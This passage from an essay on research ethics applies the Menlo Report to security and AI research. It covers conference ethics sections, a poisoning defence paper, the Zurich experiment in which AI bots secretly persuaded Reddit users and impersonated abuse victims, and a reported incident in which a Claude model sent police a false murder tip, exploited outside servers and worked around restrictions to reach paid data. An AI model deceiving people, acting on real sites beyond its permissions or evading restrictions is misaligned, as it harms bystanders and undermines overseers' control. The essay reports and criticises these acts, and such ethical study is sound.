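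The table also understates what Menlo covers. The coders counted only legal compliance under the fourth principle and omitted transparency and accountability. They recorded the disclosure of software flaws separately and found it in 257 papers (22.3%), although Menlo treats the timing of disclosure as a question of justice.

Only 36 papers (3.1%) named Menlo, while 251 contained something that matched one of its principles. Sri Ramulu and colleagues infer that researchers find the principles a useful framework for reporting. The counts don't establish this, because consent, confidentiality and fair payment were standard in research with human subjects long before 2012.

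Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the same conferences for ethics-related terms, which appeared in 22.3% of papers from 2024 and almost none from the late 2000s. The share was highest at USENIX Security (28.3%), which gave authors detailed guidance, and lowest at CCS (16.5%), which gave them little. The guidance and the mix of research topics may each explain some of the difference. Hantke and colleagues warn that the rise over time could partly reflect growth in research with human participants.

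Published papers can show which precautions authors chose to report and which ones reviewers have learned to expect, but they are poor evidence of how researchers behaved. Reviewers can judge only the write-up, and one told Sri Ramulu and colleagues, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically." Papers also omit much of the care that researchers take. One interviewee had changed a network scan so that it would not crash old equipment, and several had dropped projects because they could find no acceptable way to do them. Dropped projects produce no papers, and studies rejected on ethical grounds do not appear in the conference's proceedings. The interviews fill some of these gaps, though people who agree to talk about research ethics probably care about it more than most and may describe their own conduct favorably.

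The interviews also suggest that researchers rarely reason from Menlo step by step. Most relied on instinct, experience and what their supervisors had taught them, and usually defined ethics as weighing harm against benefit. Reviewers' instincts also differ. One researcher complained of colleagues who insisted that ethics was clear-cut, yet would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall and accept one on China's national firewall. Another said a reviewer had criticised their study, wrongly assuming that students at their university shared rooms.

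### The mandatory ethics section

To get more of this reasoning into print, USENIX Security required every paper for its 2025 conference to discuss ethics and gave authors an extra page for this. The rule surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the ethics section was missing.

These authors had failed a formal requirement, and the figure doesn't measure how many had done unethical research. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the programme chairs' numbers, which cover breaches of all the submission policies. The chairs rejected 245 papers in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submitted that year. If the 245 are the rejections that Hantke and colleagues describe, the rate fell to about 9% or less in the second cycle, so most authors learned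 the rule quickly.

Researchers can learn to include an ethics section without learning to think about ethics. Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior members of the field, most of whom had chaired programme committees, and ten junior researchers. More than half said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, and one said they had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. But junior researchers also described copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. One senior member compared strict enforcement to complex password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. A well-written ethics section is therefore weak evidence that anyone on the team considered the questions in it.

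Inconsistency between conferences gives authors another reason to do the minimum. Half of the interviewees complained that guidelines changed from year to year, and one had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Hantke and colleagues propose common policies for all four conferences and a shared body to maintain them. They would keep the ethics section mandatory, but authors could certify that their paper does not need a longer discussion by answering four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed.

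USENIX Security, by contrast, has relaxed its ethics appendix requirement. For the 2026 conference, it required the appendix and could reject a paper without review if it was missing (USENIX, 2025). For 2027, it made the appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged" (USENIX, 2026).

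## Applying the report to AI research

Some AI researchers cite *The Menlo Report* in the ethics sections of their papers. Most proposals for reviewing AI research build on the Belmont Report instead, even those that include something close to Menlo's fourth principle.

### Two AI papers that use Menlo

In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) present a defence against poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the few labelled examples used to adapt a large pre-trained model to a new task. They name Menlo in their ethics section and give each principle one sentence. Under respect for persons, they write that they used public datasets and so avoided violating anyone's privacy. Under justice, they write that the method applies in many domains, "ensuring equitable access to robust AI technologies".

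Neither conclusion follows, because a public dataset can include people who never agreed to be in it, and a method's breadth is little evidence of who has the computing power to run it. One variant took about an hour on a test that the basic version finished in six seconds. The sentence on law mentions compliance with "ethical guidelines" but no laws. A short section is proportionate, since a mathematical defence tested on standard benchmarks endangers few people. But the four sentences would fit almost any paper on AI security with small changes, so a reviewer learns very little from them.

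In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) made ethical questions part of the study's design. They used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes for the children and their families at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Their ethics appendix cites Belmont and Menlo and assesses the design under all four principles. Salganik, whose textbook also teaches the four principles, is one of the team.

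The four assessments are brief here too, but the team also asked whether someone could foreseeably use predictions of each outcome to harm many people, and whether someone could use them to help many people. The team predicted every outcome for which it saw no such potential for harm. If it saw potential for both harm and help, the default was to predict the outcome, and if it saw only potential for harm, the default was to leave the outcome out. The team discussed both kinds of case before deciding. It dropped two survey questions, which asked whether the teenager had ever liked a girl, or a boy, as more than a friend.

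Those two models posed little risk to the families in the survey because nobody was going to deploy them. The danger was that someone might later use a similar model to guess other teenagers' sexual orientation. Those teenagers are what the Menlo Report calls affected non-subjects, and the team protected them by changing the study.

The appendix still has gaps. It does not list the potentially harmful outcomes that the team discussed and kept. It relies on the consent that families gave to the original survey, without addressing whether that consent covered this use. Under justice, it argues that Black, Hispanic and low-income families, who are numerous in the sample, would benefit from any improvement in practice. But the same families would suffer most if welfare agencies or courts used the findings badly.

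### Proposals that start from Belmont

*NIST Researchers Suggest Historical Precedent for Ethical AI Research* (2024) announces a paper by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It mentions Belmont and the Common Rule, but not Menlo. Kristen Greene and her co-authors want all AI research with human subjects, including research by companies, to follow Belmont's three principles. They think training on data scraped from the web without consent violates respect for persons. On justice, they worry more about people being left out than about people being wrongly included, because face recognition trained mainly on one demographic group is worse at telling members of other groups apart. They do not ask for more regulation, so companies could choose not to follow the principles.

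Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has more leverage because researchers must complete it before they receive their grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) cites Belmont but not Menlo. It starts from a gap in the Common Rule, under which review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Applicants to a Stanford AI funding programme therefore write a statement about risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how their design reduces those risks. At least two faculty members from different fields comment on each proposal.

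In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The lead researchers of 23 small projects answered a survey, in which 58% said the review had influenced their design and all said they were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, since a third of those surveyed did not reply and a few of those interviewed had applied partly because of the review. The review's influence could also be modest. One team was working on stress sensors for the workplace, which an oppressive employer could misuse. It satisfied the panel by promising to explain its privacy protections in all its papers.

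Bernstein and colleagues planned to extend the review to fields such as bioengineering and sustainability. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) lists the review, along with similar bodies at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, as an alternative to conventional review boards.

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to analyze 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS. The model identified 838 that collected new data from people. Only 25.8% of these reported an independent ethics review, and 17.5% reported consent. Among the NeurIPS papers, 53.6% reported a review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. McKee only spot-checked the model's work, and as with security papers, researchers may have taken precautions they did not report.

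McKee proposes four principles: autonomy, beneficence, justice and accountability. The first three come from Belmont. McKee adds accountability because companies do much of the research and have far more money and legal help than the participants, whom they sometimes ask to sign confidentiality agreements. Menlo, which McKee does not cite, already included accountability in its fourth principle. McKee's version covers explaining research and answering for it, but not legal due diligence.

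The NeurIPS code of ethics addresses many of the same issues as Belmont and Menlo, though its rules name neither. Authors must submit research with human participants to their institution's review process, or to an informal equivalent if none exists. They should get consent from people whose data they collect "or explain why they were unable to do so", which is looser than Menlo's four conditions for waiving consent. The code goes a little further than Menlo on law by requiring authors who could not comply with a law because of human rights violations to supply additional information.

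*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) offers the NeurIPS code and the USENIX Security rules as examples for other conferences. Of the passages it quotes, only the USENIX one mentions the Menlo Report.

| Work | Framework it names | Who makes the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Menlo | The authors, in the paper |
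| Cantrell and colleagues | Belmont and Menlo | The authors during design, as well as a review board |
| NIST announcement | Belmont | Researchers and companies, by choice |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Belmont | A faculty panel, before the grant |
| McKee | Belmont | An independent body before the study, and the researchers throughout |
| NeurIPS code | Neither | Authors and their institutions |

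### The Reddit experiment under the four principles

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they used dozens of accounts. Users of the forum mark replies that have changed their view, and the team used these marks to measure success. According to a draft of the findings quoted by the news site iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025.

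The forum's users were human subjects because the researchers interacted with them, so Belmont alone covers much of the case. Menlo's stakeholder analysis adds the volunteer moderators, people who only read the discussions, and propagandists who might learn from the results.

**Respect for persons.** The forum's users did not consent to the experiment. The researchers falsely told the AI model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so they had evidently thought about the issue. They could argue for a waiver because a warning would have spoiled the results. But the moderators pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. A copy can't show whether the original poster would have changed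 their mind, but the Zurich team could have recruited volunteers who knew that some of their opponents might be machines.

The design does worse on the conditions about risk and welfare. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, one bot posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. The site also reports that the bots had access to personal attributes of the people they were answering. A user with a history of abuse could have taken the false counsellor's comments for professional advice. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that participants must know about potential risks "even if those risks are low".

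**Beneficence.** The researchers said, "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They argued that the study explored the threat from persuasive AI, and they had reviewed the comments before posting them. The threat is real, and according to the draft, no user suspected that AI had written the comments. But the researchers' review did not stop the bot from posing as a rape victim. They later decided not to publish, so users bore the risk without the public getting a finished paper to examine.

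**Justice.** The team seems to have chosen the forum for convenience, since its users were willing to argue and it had a ready-made score. But the forum was also relevant to a study of persuasion, and its users had invited challenges to their opinions, though from other people rather than bots. The stronger objection is that the bots posed as abuse survivors and Black men, groups that gained nothing from it.

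**Respect for law and public interest.** Under Menlo, legal due diligence includes a platform's usage policies. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI and automated accounts. Reddit banned the accounts involved and prepared legal demands. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds, according to The Express Tribune. The researchers remained anonymous, which makes it difficult to hold them accountable.

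The researchers said they had ethics approval, but it may not have covered the experiment they ran. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed a wider project of four studies, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports the university's statement that the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force. The university also promised an investigation and stricter review. The moderators accused the team of switching to personalised arguments when the committee had authorised only arguments based on general values.

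A board applying Menlo should have refused this design, but it could reasonably have approved one with informed volunteers and no invented victims. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025), in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, likewise condemn this experiment but do not reject all experiments on platforms.

### A false murder tip and the affected non-subject

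On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages had a police tip form. The model wrote as a witness and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. The tip was filtered as spam, and no detective followed it up.

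Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September and disclosed it on 9 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The same disclosure described other unintended actions on real websites. Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data.

Applying Menlo to this incident is the author's own idea, not Anthropic's or the press's. Anthropic was testing a model and had no human subjects in the usual sense, so a board that looked only for human subjects could have ended its review there. With Menlo's question about harm, the board would also consider the detectives who might have chased the tip, a passer-by they might have suspected, and the victim's relatives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police spoke of "real victims, grieving families".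 All of these people are clearly affected non-subjects.

Menlo's other questions are useful here too. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Even a quick stakeholder analysis might have caught this, because someone usually reads what is submitted through a form on a public website. Menlo also asks whether an isolated network would give the same results. Copies of websites would have been safer, though less realistic. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. A plan for notifying people is of little use if the researchers take 72 days to notice that something has gone wrong. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

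The incident also exposes a difficulty that the Menlo Report did not have to address. Someone who scans the internet may not know who owns each machine, but does know what the scanner will send. Anthropic did not know which pages the model would visit or what it would do there. Nobody can list every stakeholder in such a test, so the assessor has to judge types of action, such as reading a page, filling in a form or running code on someone else's server, and decide which ones to block.

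### Where the model fits and where it strains

The Menlo Report suits AI research that resembles network research, in which a small team can affect thousands of people it will never meet and published results can help attackers. A study of how AI changes people's minds is useful to propagandists, so the Zurich team would have had to consider how much detail to publish even if every user had consented.

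The Menlo Report is harder to apply to people whose data trains a model. A person who wrote a forum post years ago did not join a study, and the post was public, so a review board may find no private information in it. Menlo's question about harm covers more cases, but the harm to any one writer is usually tiny or untraceable. Consent for a single purpose also does not suit a model with thousands of uses. Under Menlo, platform owners can sometimes consent on their customers' behalf, and OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content. That agreement may satisfy Menlo's wording, but it does not show that the people who wrote the posts would agree.

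Harm to society after the research is also hard to assess. Menlo counts society as a stakeholder, which goes further than the Common Rule allows a board to go, but the harm depends on what other people later build. One team in the Stanford trial proposed models for analysing satellite and similar images. It argued that the project added little risk because authoritarian states could already collect the data to train their own models. The panel noted that this argument rested on an assumption, but let the project proceed without requiring a reply. The Spamalytics team had argued similarly that the spam would have been sent anyway. Cantrell and colleagues' two questions are more demanding because a team must make a decision about each outcome, but the answers still depend on the team's guesses about future politics.

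Research ethics standards are hard to enforce on companies. The Common Rule does not bind privately funded research, and McKee notes that companies sometimes deny that product testing is research, since it does not aim to produce general knowledge. The Menlo Report does not bind anyone either, and conference ethics committees do not review a company's model tests unless the company submits a paper.

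### The human-rights alternative

Mary Gray of Microsoft Research proposes a different foundation in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024). One of her examples is an experiment in which Facebook and Cornell University manipulated the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without their knowledge to see whether emotions spread online. She thinks Belmont is a good starting point but too individualistic for AI, which models whole groups. Even if every contributor consents, the resulting system could harm their community. Gray wants researchers to respect the rights of everyone a model is meant to represent and to give them a part in the research. Her example of this approach is ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 sign-language videos. Signers helped run the project, and contributors gave informed consent and could withdraw their data.

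Gray criticises Belmont and does not mention Menlo, so a defender can reply that Menlo already answers part of her objection. Menlo covers people outside the study, counts society as a stakeholder and includes the public interest. It also gives reviewers specific things to check, such as the four conditions for a waiver, whereas reviewers applying a general duty to respect rights must work out what it requires. Rights can also conflict. For example, an experiment on secret political bots might protect people's freedom to form their own opinions while violating the autonomy of those it deceives. ASL Citizen worked with a community that researchers could identify and invite, but no comparable group exists for a model trained on much of the web.

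These replies are good on scope and practicality, but they do not answer Gray's point about participation. Outside the rules on consent, Menlo does not require researchers to ask stakeholders what they think. The Zurich team could have written a careful stakeholder analysis without speaking to any of the moderators, who could have quickly told them that the forum banned bots. The university's ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before experiments of this kind.
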